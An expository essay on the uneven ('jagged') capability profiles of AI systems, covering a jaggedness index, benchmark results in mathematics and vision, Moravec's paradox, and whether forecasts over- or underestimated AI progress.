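# Uneven AI capabilities and the question of whether AI has been overestimated or underestimated

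## Uneven capabilities and the argument built on them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have uneven abilities: they can do some things that almost nobody can do, and they fail at others that nearly everyone can. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude model, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Four days later Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, published a test of questions that people find easy, and several leading models got one of them wrong: how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them? (Four.)

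Contrasts like this make it hard to say whether the world has overestimated or underestimated AI. Ten years ago, someone might have expected machines to count mugs without error long before they settled famous conjectures. That person would have been too optimistic about counting and too pessimistic about conjectures, and it isn't obvious whether they overestimated or underestimated AI overall. Some people conclude that there is no overall answer, and that surprises should be assessed separately for mathematics, vision and so on. Whether they are right depends on an argument with four premises, which requires defining a few terms first.

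### Capabilities, benchmarks and forecasts

A capability is something a system can do to a stated standard, such as translating a contract or finding the bug in a program. Kelly and colleagues distinguish between a model's ceiling (it gets a task right at least once in several tries) and its floor (it gets the task right every time, including close variants). A forecast that "AI will be able to count objects in pictures" could be true of the ceiling but false of the floor at the same time, so forecasters have to say which one they mean.

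Researchers mostly measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that allows systems to be compared. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives two examples from mathematics: GSM-8K, with more than eight thousand word problems at primary-school level, and FrontierMath, with hundreds of problems that range from undergraduate work to research. Strictly, a score is evidence only about the tasks in the benchmark. According to the essay, OpenAI's GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, probably because its training data included the earlier problems or similar ones. When researchers at Apple added an irrelevant detail to school word problems (five of the kiwis that Oliver picks are smaller than average), every model they tested did substantially worse. Those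 models are old now, but the same caution applies to any forecast settled by a benchmark score, because a system can reach the score before it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

A capability profile lists a system's performance by task or domain instead of giving one overall number. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to choose what to list. The first uses psychologists' categories of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory, which gives ten or twenty headings. The second uses practical skills such as coding and writing. These are easier for customers to interpret, but the European Commission's catalogue lists about 14,000 of them. The third is based on what people use the systems for, which may suit policymakers best, but these uses change with the economy. Morris and colleagues,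 who work at Google DeepMind, think the best choice depends on the user and the purpose.

A model's profile is then compared with a baseline, usually the average and spread of human scores on each task, taken from either ordinary adults or experts. Jaggedness is the unevenness of a capability profile relative to the human one. People's abilities are uneven too, and most adults recognise faces better than they do long division. A model therefore counts as smooth if it has the same strengths and weaknesses as people, or if it falls short of them by the same margin on every task. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept", and the argument below depends on this comparison with humans.

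A forecast of AI progress states in advance when AI will reach some milestone or how well it will score by some date. Many remarks that look like forecasts don't do this. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Three months later there was a proof. The article described the state of the problem that week and gave no date or probability for a solution, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

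### Where the word "jagged" came from

Machines can do some tasks that are hard for people yet struggle with others that people find easy. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote the best-known version of this observation in 1988, decades before an experiment on management consultants introduced the word "jagged" to describe it.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with no AI, GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, or GPT-4 plus a short training in how to prompt it. About half did 18 tasks that involved inventing and marketing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and got higher marks for quality than those without. The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands to back. The spreadsheet they were given looked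 complete, but a careful reading of the interview notes revealed details that changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent, even when they were wrong.

The team called the pattern a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that tasks that seem about equally difficult to a person can lie on opposite sides of the line between what AI does well and what it does badly. The phrase is now used to claim more than the experiment supports. Only one task lay beyond the frontier, and the team designed it, with several rounds of pretesting, so that GPT-4 would struggle. That design can show that skilled people rely on AI where they shouldn't in their own line of work, but not how much of a consultant's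 work lies on either side of the frontier. The experiment also measured people using AI, whereas most later discussion of jaggedness is about AI alone. The preregistration, the plan that the team filed beforehand, did not include the idea of a jagged frontier, so the concept is better read as an interpretation of the results than as a hypothesis that they confirmed.

The best-known version is "jagged intelligence", a phrase that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted on social media on 25 July 2024. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* (O'Toole, 2026) traces the exchange. Karpathy wanted a word for the fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems and still get wrong which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultants study, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might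 have come across the phrase before. Karpathy applied the word to the model itself rather than to consultants' work, but he kept the element of unpredictability. In a passage quoted in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026), he wrote that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which".

If models soon become good at everything, an argument that rests on their unevenness will no longer apply. Toner, who works at Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, addressed this possibility in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk at a Berkeley conference in October 2025. Toner gave four reasons to expect the unevenness to last.

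One reason for the unevenness is that some tasks are much easier to check than others. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a test. This works very well for mathematics and code, where a computer can do the testing, but nobody has a comparable test for a business strategy whose results will take five years to appear. Tasks also differ in how easily a model can be given the context it needs. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model's input, whereas a colleague of Toner's who manages grants at Georgetown has to know which guidance documents are out of date and whom to call for an exception. Toner also pointed to settings with an adversary, such as an army whose opponents try to trick its model, a problem a research group doesn't have. The last reason is the gap between cognitive and physical work, which Toner thinks is blurrier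 than people assume, since much supposedly remote work, such as advising on a laboratory set-up over video, draws on years of handling equipment.

Alpöge's proof fits the point about checking. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, and independent mathematicians had verified the proof by the next day. But a count of four coffee mugs is also very easy to check, so Toner's list can't be the whole explanation. Two of its items, context and adversaries, are also partly about the conditions in which people use a system, and a model could have a capability and still be hard to use in Georgetown's grants office.

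Toner accepted that AI may surpass humans at most or all things in the long run, and that people who expect the gaps to close may be right. One of their arguments is that AI able to automate AI research would fix its own weak spots. Toner argued that, in the meantime, capabilities arrive in some order, with gaps between them, and that this order and these gaps deserve as much attention as the end point. The order and the gaps are also most of what anyone scoring forecasts can assess.

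### Surprises in two directions

A forecast error is the difference between what someone predicted and what happened. For a milestone, it is the forecast date minus the actual date; for a benchmark, it is the actual score minus the forecast score. Both are positive when AI did better than the forecast.

A positive error, or upward surprise, means the forecaster underestimated the capability. If someone predicts that AI will first prove a certain theorem in 2040 and it does so in 2026, the error is plus 14 years. A negative error, or downward surprise, means the forecaster overestimated the capability. If someone predicts that the best model will score 95% on a picture-counting test by the end of 2026 and it scores 80%, the error is minus 15 points.

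Jaggedness is easy to confuse with surprise, but jaggedness compares a model with people, while surprise compares it with a forecast. A model that counts mugs worse than a child does is still an upward surprise to anyone who expected it to do even worse. And a forecaster who knew exactly how uneven models would be in 2026 would not have been surprised by a very jagged profile. The second premise below is meant to connect the two.

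### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case against a single verdict runs like this:

1. Capability is a profile, and the order in which tasks are difficult for AI differs from the order in which they are difficult for people.
2. Forecasters lean on the human order when they judge what AI will be able to do and when.
3. Their errors therefore take different signs in different domains: upward surprises in some, downward surprises in others.
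4. No way of weighting the domains against each other is privileged.

Conclusion: the question "was AI overestimated or underestimated?" has no determinate answer, and people should count surprises domain by domain.

The sections that follow test each premise, so what matters for now is what each one says and how they fit together.

The first premise is that ranking tasks by how well they are done gives a different order for AI models than for people. The Yale Review's essay makes the related claim that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI.

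The second premise is that forecasters judge how soon a machine will do something by how hard it seems for a person, or for a clever person. This habit would be natural. A bar exam works as a test of people partly because no candidate has memorised a large part of the internet, and someone who interprets a model's pass as they would a graduate's assumes, without noticing, that the same is true of the model.

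The third premise is supposed to follow from these two. Forecasters predict too late a date for tasks that are hard for people and comparatively easy for machines, and too early a date for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. The premise requires these errors to differ in *sign*, not just in size. If forecasters had been far too pessimistic about mathematics and slightly too pessimistic about vision, their errors would differ greatly in size, but "underestimated" would still be the right answer to the overall question.

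When the signs differ, the weights determine whether AI was overestimated or underestimated overall. Suppose a forecaster was 20 points too low on a mathematics benchmark and 10 points too high on a vision benchmark. With equal weights, the average error is plus 5, so the forecaster underestimated AI. If vision gets three quarters of the weight, the average becomes minus 2.5, and the forecaster overestimated it. The fourth premise is that no fact makes one of these weightings the correct one.

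The conclusion claims both that the overall question has no answer and that the tallies should be kept separate. Someone could think the overall question has a good answer and still keep the tallies separate, because a hospital buying software to read scans learns more from the record on images than from an average that includes theorem proving. The claim that the overall question has no answer is stronger, and it needs all four premises.

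## How uneven current models are, and how to measure it

Testing the first premise requires a way to measure how much a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. Morris and colleagues proposed one, the jaggedness index, in January 2026.

### The jaggedness index

The index first puts every task on the same scale. If people average μ on a task, with a standard deviation of σ (a measure of how widely their scores spread), and the model scores x, then the model's z-score is (x − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations by which it beats the average person. A z-score of zero means the model is average. If human scores follow a bell curve, a z-score of 2 puts the model ahead of about 98% of people, and a z-score of −1 puts it ahead of 16%.

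On some tasks models are so far ahead of people that one enormous z-score could swamp all the others. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores at a limit C, which they set at 3 in their example: anything above 3 counts as 3, and anything below −3 counts as −3. For task i, the clipped score is

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The index, J, is the standard deviation of these clipped scores over all N tasks:

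$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

Here z̄′, the average of the clipped scores, measures how good the model is overall compared with people. J measures how much the scores vary from task to task, and lies between 0 and C.

The paper's example uses two Google models and two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a 15-question competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

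| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Average z-score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics z-score, for instance, is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both benchmarks but improved more on the puzzles, where its predecessor was weak, so J fell by about 0.6, meaning that Gemini became more even on these two tasks.

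Two tasks are too few to show that Gemini became less uneven in general, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. If both models had scored −1.5 on a third task, J would be about 1.5 for each, and the improvement would disappear. The mathematics baseline also comes from people who enter competitions, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle baseline comes from a more ordinary group. Measured against ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would probably reach the limit of 3, which would raise its J from 1.50 to about 2.

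A model with full marks on both benchmarks would still count as slightly jagged, with a J of 0.47. Its z-scores would differ (2.50 and 1.57) because people's scores on the puzzles are high and widely spread.

A model with a J of 0 can still be far from human level. If its z-score were 2.5 on every task, its J would be 0, but it would beat about 99% of people on each task. To judge how capable a model is, one therefore needs its average z-score as well as J.

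Individual people are uneven too, and the baseline is an average over many of them, so a J above 0 doesn't mean that a model is unlike any person. If people's scores on two mental tests follow bell curves and correlate at a plausible 0.5, about 7% of people would have a gap between their z-scores at least as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about 0.25% would have one at least as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The paper's worked example doesn't compare a model's J with the distribution of J among individuals, which one would want to do before calling the model unusually jagged.

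### One model, three task lists

J also depends on the list of tasks. The same model could have quite different profiles if the list were based on human cognitive abilities, practical skills, or what people use the systems for, which are the three options Morris and colleagues give.

The same model can have a different average and a different J depending on which tasks are listed. To illustrate with invented shares, suppose a model has a z-score of 2 on everything that involves language, mathematics or code, and −1 on everything that involves careful looking or handling objects. In a list of cognitive abilities, three in ten might be weak areas for the model, which gives an average of 1.1 and a J of 1.37. A catalogue of practical skills covers many manual jobs, so perhaps six in ten entries are weak areas, which lowers the average to 0.2 and raises J to 1.47. Customers may rarely ask for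 things the model does badly, so in a list of their requests the weak share might be only one in twenty, which gives an average of 1.85 and a J of 0.65.

Morris and colleagues point out that a short list can hide spikes and dips inside its categories. For example, models do well on many standard tests of image understanding, so a single "vision" category could conceal the failures described below.

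### Peaks in mathematics

AI's most striking successes in late 2026 were in mathematics. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had worked through the proof and explained it. A proof of the full hypothesis, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, followed on 20 November. On the same day, according to Williams, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. Their result was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

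A person had a substantial part in the Riemann proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) recounts that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof also covers a generalisation of the hypothesis to a wider family of functions. But proving a theorem and explaining the proof are different capabilities, even within one field, and the proof is much less impressive as an explanation. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

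Scores on fixed tests are also near their maximum. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

The jaggedness index handles such feats badly. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before November, so the human average and standard deviation were both zero, and calculating a z-score would require dividing by zero. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that tasks beyond human ability cause this kind of problem. Clipping gives a usable number, but it scores a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years the same as an exam result that one person in a thousand achieves.

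### Valleys in vision

Some of the year's lowest scores come from tasks that require careful looking. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether models can keep going back to a picture as they reason about it. Its benchmark, ActiveVision, has 85 puzzles, five for each of 17 kinds of task. Some tasks involve counting things scattered across the picture, such as the closed loops in a tangle of rope. Others involve following a path through a maze or along a winding curve, and the rest involve comparing fine details in different places. A program draws each puzzle from random shapes, so the researchers know the exact answer, and an image generator then makes it look like a photograph. Only an exactly correct answer counts.

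Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per puzzle. The best of six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nine puzzles, or 10.6%, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved three. Letting GPT-5.5 reason longer raised its cost per puzzle nearly a hundredfold, but its score rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%.

The models' errors suggest that the problem lies in what they extract from the picture. They undercounted more as the number of objects grew. They usually went wrong within the first step or two when listing points or regions along a curve. When asked to find differences between two panels, they mostly answered that there were none.

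Scores rose considerably when models could write and run code. Claude Fable 5 reached 50.6% this way, though each puzzle took about 14 minutes and cost $7.63. The code often misclassified realistic textures, such as treating a shadowed hedge as an open corridor, and the model didn't detect the error when it looked at the result. Morris and colleagues distinguish between measuring a model alone and measuring a system that includes its tools, and here the two scores differ by a factor of more than ten.

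ActiveVision is a small test, with three human participants and synthetic pictures, and its designers chose tasks that can't be solved from a single verbal description of the picture. It shows a deep weakness in one part of vision, but not how much of vision that part makes up. It also exposes a problem with clipping at −3. The three people's scores had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, which would put GPT-5.5 almost 48 standard deviations below them, but the index would record −3. A model that scored 90% would also get −3, so J would miss nearly all the progress from GPT-5.5's score to 90%.

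The models in that test predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and evidence about newer ones is mixed. *SpaceAct* (2026) tests how well models act in a three-dimensional environment, using what they observe to decide what to do next. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 84.1%, but the seven weakest of the ten models averaged 25.6%. The research group Epoch AI tracks how often models can spot assembly mistakes in a photograph of IKEA furniture. The best result rose from 28% in November 2025 to about 80% in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026).

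Counting has improved less. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a November test of basic visual perception, counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even though stronger models had higher overall accuracy. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, 16% of the 2,876 questions were answered incorrectly by all eight models in all three runs. Failures shared by models from different companies are better evidence of a common weakness than a poor result from one model.

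*TuringSpace* (2026) helps locate that weakness by testing models on interactive puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts. Across the leading models, 57.1% of failures came from misperceiving the scene, most often its depth, and only 7.4% came from errors in operating the screen. One model rotated a crooked photograph to straighten it, checked it, judged it level and submitted it while it was still three degrees off. This resembles what happened with code in ActiveVision and suggests that a model that misreads a picture may also misread its own correction.

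### Easy questions, asked more than once

Humanity's First Exam, the source of the coffee-mug question, gives a different impression because its best scores are high. Kelly and colleagues began with failures that people had shared on social media, such as botched counts and ignored instructions, and grouped them under 23 narrow abilities. They then wrote new questions, each of which had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and absurd to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to get each question wrong at least once in four tries.

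The finished exam has 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four. Each family contains an original question and three variations with changed wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

In tests by Kelly and colleagues, the top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The same models averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variations, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 had a rate of succeeding at least once that was 80 percentage points higher than its rate of succeeding every time.

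Much of the drop among the top models comes from applying a stricter rule to a small error rate. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it gets four in a row right about 89% of the time. A 3% error rate is still a real problem for a company that wants to automate thousands of simple decisions, but it is a much smaller weakness than the one on ActiveVision.

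Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The 73% partly depends on how many prompts contain pictures. Still, these findings and the ActiveVision results suggest that longer reasoning does little to help a model that has misread the image.

### Three kinds of unevenness

The tests so far mix three things that people call jaggedness: differences in performance between domains, between near-identical questions, and between repeated tries at the same question.

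Differences between domains are what the argument about forecasts needs, and they are harder to establish than a table of scores suggests. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.3% in physical engineering and 35.7% in scientific computing. The second set of tasks may simply be harder for everyone, so without human scores the difference says nothing about jaggedness. Comparing models with each other avoids part of this problem. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, used Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Astra led on mathematics, with a record 170, but its 164 on software engineering was below the 167 of Claude Fable 5.1. That shows that two leading models have differently shaped profiles, though not how either shape compares with a person's. (How closely scores on different benchmarks move together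 is a question for a later section.)

Two studies compare models with people. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 258 experiments from cognitive science, mostly on everyday judgments such as who is to blame for an accident. On text, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, whereas one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. Newer models matched people more closely, but this improvement was far slower than the improvement in mathematics and coding scores. The results are weaker evidence of poor everyday reasoning than they look, because many of the questions have no correct answer. The experiments measure how closely models resemble people, and a model could be competent at everyday reasoning without resembling them.

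*Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the first premise. The team showed people and models pictures of stacked objects and asked for the total, including hidden objects that must be supporting the others. They also asked simpler questions about each picture, such as how many columns or layers it had. People's answers followed the expected hierarchy, in which the total builds on the parts. The best models often got the total right and the simpler questions wrong. So the order of difficulty for models can differ from the human one even within a single picture, although the team accepts that a model may reach the total without going through those steps.

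For the other two kinds, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows a distinction from psychological testing. Parallel-forms reliability is whether different versions of a test give the same result. A model lacks it if its answer changes when someone alters an irrelevant detail, as happened with the undersized kiwis. Test-retest reliability is whether the same test gives the same result twice. Humanity's First Exam requires both, so we can't tell from its 85.8% which of them the models lack.

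Testing models several times can reveal differences that don't show up in a single run. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its sibling GPT-6 Sol had first-run scores too close to tell apart. But Astra solved all 25 problems in each of three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three. The opposite approach is to count only the best of several tries. On *OWE-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6%, but scored 68.3% when only the best of eight tries counted.

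The jaggedness index uses one score per task, so whoever calculates it has to choose a scoring rule. Humanity's First Exam shows up as a weakness for the top five models under the strictest rule, but they all score 100% if one success in four attempts is enough.

### Tests built from failures

Several of these benchmarks exaggerate models' weaknesses because of how their designers chose the questions. Suppose a model answers 99% of 10,000 simple questions correctly, and a researcher builds a test from the 100 it missed. Its original answers score 0% on that test. If half the misses were random slips that it wouldn't repeat, it will score 50% on a second attempt, which is still far below its 99% accuracy on the full set.

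Researchers have used this kind of filter on hard questions as well as easy ones. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, excludes every candidate question that any of the leading models tested could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). The low scores at its release in early 2025 were therefore partly a result of its design. The core set of *Embodied First Exam* (2026) leaves out tasks the team judged easy and tasks that GPT-6 Luna had already solved. The paper reports that this lowers success rates by different amounts for different groups of tasks. The filter can therefore create some of the unevenness that appears when domains are compared.

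The filter in Humanity's First Exam is milder, since a question could qualify if one of five older models got it wrong once. But the failure also had to look absurd, which selects for the same contrast between human and machine difficulty that the exam illustrates. The exam is good evidence that some questions are easy for people but hard for models, and it can help compare models that weren't used in the filtering. However, it doesn't measure how common such questions are among all the easy questions someone might ask.

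### How fast a valley can fill

ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, tests AI systems in game-like environments without giving them rules or instructions. Each system has to explore, work out how the environment behaves and what the goal might be, and plan how to reach it. In March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026) gives the figure as 0.51%, against a human average of 48%.

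ARC Prize lists scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September, and 100% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. A weakness that looked like a basic inability to learn from experience had disappeared in about six months. ActiveVision's 10.6% dates from July, so it may not reflect what models can do by December.

The setup accounts for some of that rise. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, with an adapted setup that preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The reasoning settings also differed, so the setup may not explain the whole gap.

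Not every model does well on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

The choice of setup can determine whether a forecast turns out too low or too high. A prediction in March that the best OpenAI model would score 80% by early September would have been about 20 points too low under the adapted setup and about 17 points too high under the standard one.

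## Moravec's paradox and the order in which machines learn

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This observation, called Moravec's paradox, is the best-known reason to accept the first premise, that different tasks are difficult for AI and for people. But people use the name for several claims, some much better supported than others.

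### What Moravec wrote

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made people extremely good at both, and these skills don't impress anyone because everyone has them. Abstract thought, which Moravec called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people haven't mastered it. He argued that it seems hard because people are bad at it, and that machines needn't share that weakness.

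In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) tried to quantify the difference. He compared the nerve circuits in the human retina with computer programs that did similar work, and estimated that matching one retina would take a billion calculations per second and matching a whole brain would take ten trillion. By his estimate, an average computer of the time was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world.

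The early history of AI suggested that reasoning was easier to automate than perception and movement. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems about as well as first-year university students. When researchers attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

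### Three claims under one name

In the popular version of the paradox, whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. If that were true, a forecaster could predict the order of AI progress by ranking tasks from hardest to easiest for people.

A more modest claim is that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, wrote that the two are "at best weakly" correlated. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at outlining every cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Erdil still thinks the two kinds of difficulty are related. Brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so one would expect the same tasks to be hard for both, but he thinks natural selection has obscured that correlation by acting more strongly on some human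 abilities than on others.

Moravec's own claim was specifically about perception and movement. It could be true even if all other tasks, including every kind of office work, were about as hard for machines as for people.

The first premise holds as long as a task's difficulty for humans is only weakly correlated with its difficulty for machines. The two rankings of tasks will then differ, even if one is not the reverse of the other.

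### The tasks that nobody counts

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. Narayanan (2026) argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that testing it would require sampling tasks, rating how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plotting the results. He wrote that nobody had done this as of January 2026.

Researchers instead think of examples from problems the field finds interesting. Playing noughts and crosses and measuring the brightness of an image are easy for both people and machines, so programmers solve thousands of such problems without anyone remarking on it. Picking hit songs and reading undeciphered scripts are hard for both, so few serious researchers work on them. That leaves tasks such as playing football, which people can do and machines can't yet, and searching the web, where the reverse is true. Anyone who looks only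 at these will think that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa.

This effect can be strong. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each cell of a two-by-two table, and researchers notice only a tenth of the tasks on which people and machines agree.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 100 tasks, 10 noticed | 100 tasks, all noticed |
| Hard for people | 100 tasks, all noticed | 100 tasks, 10 noticed |

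In a symmetrical table like this one, the correlation equals the number of agreeing tasks minus the number of disagreeing ones, divided by the total. Across all 400 tasks it is zero. Among the 220 that researchers notice, it is (20 − 200)/220, or about −0.82.

The same filter can hide a positive relationship. With 150 tasks in each agreeing cell and 50 in each disagreeing cell, the true correlation is +0.5, but the correlation among the noticed tasks is −0.54. Any true correlation below +0.82 would appear negative.

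Memory could have the same effect on people who have never done AI research. In online discussions of the paradox, some have argued that people remember only the cases that went against their expectations. People don't tell stories about a computer that can add 2 and 3, or about one that fails to predict a war, because neither is surprising.

Selection changes how many tasks of each kind people notice, but it can't make an easy task hard. The ActiveVision picture puzzles are easy for people, and GPT-5.5 failed them. So the famous examples still show that the difficulty rankings for people and machines differ, but not by how much. They therefore support neither the reversal nor Erdil's weak correlation. Testing those claims requires measuring both kinds of difficulty on the same set of tasks.

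Two studies have done this since Narayanan's essay. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long computer tasks and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. Tasks that would take a person longer were more often hard for agents, which is the opposite of what Moravec's paradox predicts. Agents found 76.3% of tasks over two hours hard, compared with 57.4% of those between half an hour and two hours and 44.4% of shorter ones. When the shorter tasks, which people find easy, were hard for agents, it was often because they required quick or careful looking, such as closing a pop-up window that moves around the screen.

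*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) compared people and three models on 100 puzzles of five types, all simple enough for both to solve reliably. It measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text the models generated while reasoning. Within a type, people and models mostly agreed on which puzzles were harder, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

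The negative figure is not a good estimate for tasks in general, because it depends heavily on which five types of puzzle the researchers picked. A set without arithmetic or mazes could have given a different answer. The contrast between the two results is more informative. Mazes that people find harder tend to be harder for models too, but people's sense that arithmetic is harder than mazes is a poor guide to what models find difficult. The first premise therefore looks most secure as a claim about different *kinds* of task.

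### What makes a task come early

Erdil keeps Moravec's evolutionary explanation for why machines learn some skills before others, but narrows it. He argues that a skill's age isn't enough to make it hard for machines, because basic communication is very old and computers still exchange information far faster than people do. The skill must also have mattered enough for survival and reproduction that natural selection kept improving it.

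According to Erdil, natural selection improved the way the brain learns. The genome is far too small to specify the strength of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. It can encode only a general design, a learning method and some instincts, and each person has to learn the rest. People therefore have excellent methods for learning to see and move, and much worse ones for learning algebra. A machine with poorer methods can compensate by training on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, as language models do with text.

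This account also suggests why the paradox is surprising. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outstrip everyone else. Long selection has left little variation in muscle control, so it looks easy compared with chess. Erdil turned this into a rule of thumb that the bigger the gap between typical and outstanding people with the same amount of training, the earlier AI should automate the task. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies a similar measure to the US labour market, along with the amount of available data, the role of unwritten know-how, and the efficiency of human and machine algorithms.

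In December 2024, Erdil used this reasoning to predict that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science relatively early, along with software engineering, novel-writing and parts of senior management. He expected the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to take longer to automate.

Other explanations don't involve evolution. Machines may first learn whatever has the most training data. They may do best where a computer can check the answers, which was one of Toner's reasons for expecting jaggedness to last, or in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are fixed and nothing outside them matters. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss another possible factor, the consequences of mistakes. Narayanan finds AI research assistants more useful than shopping agents because a poor draft does little harm, while a wrong purchase wastes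 money.

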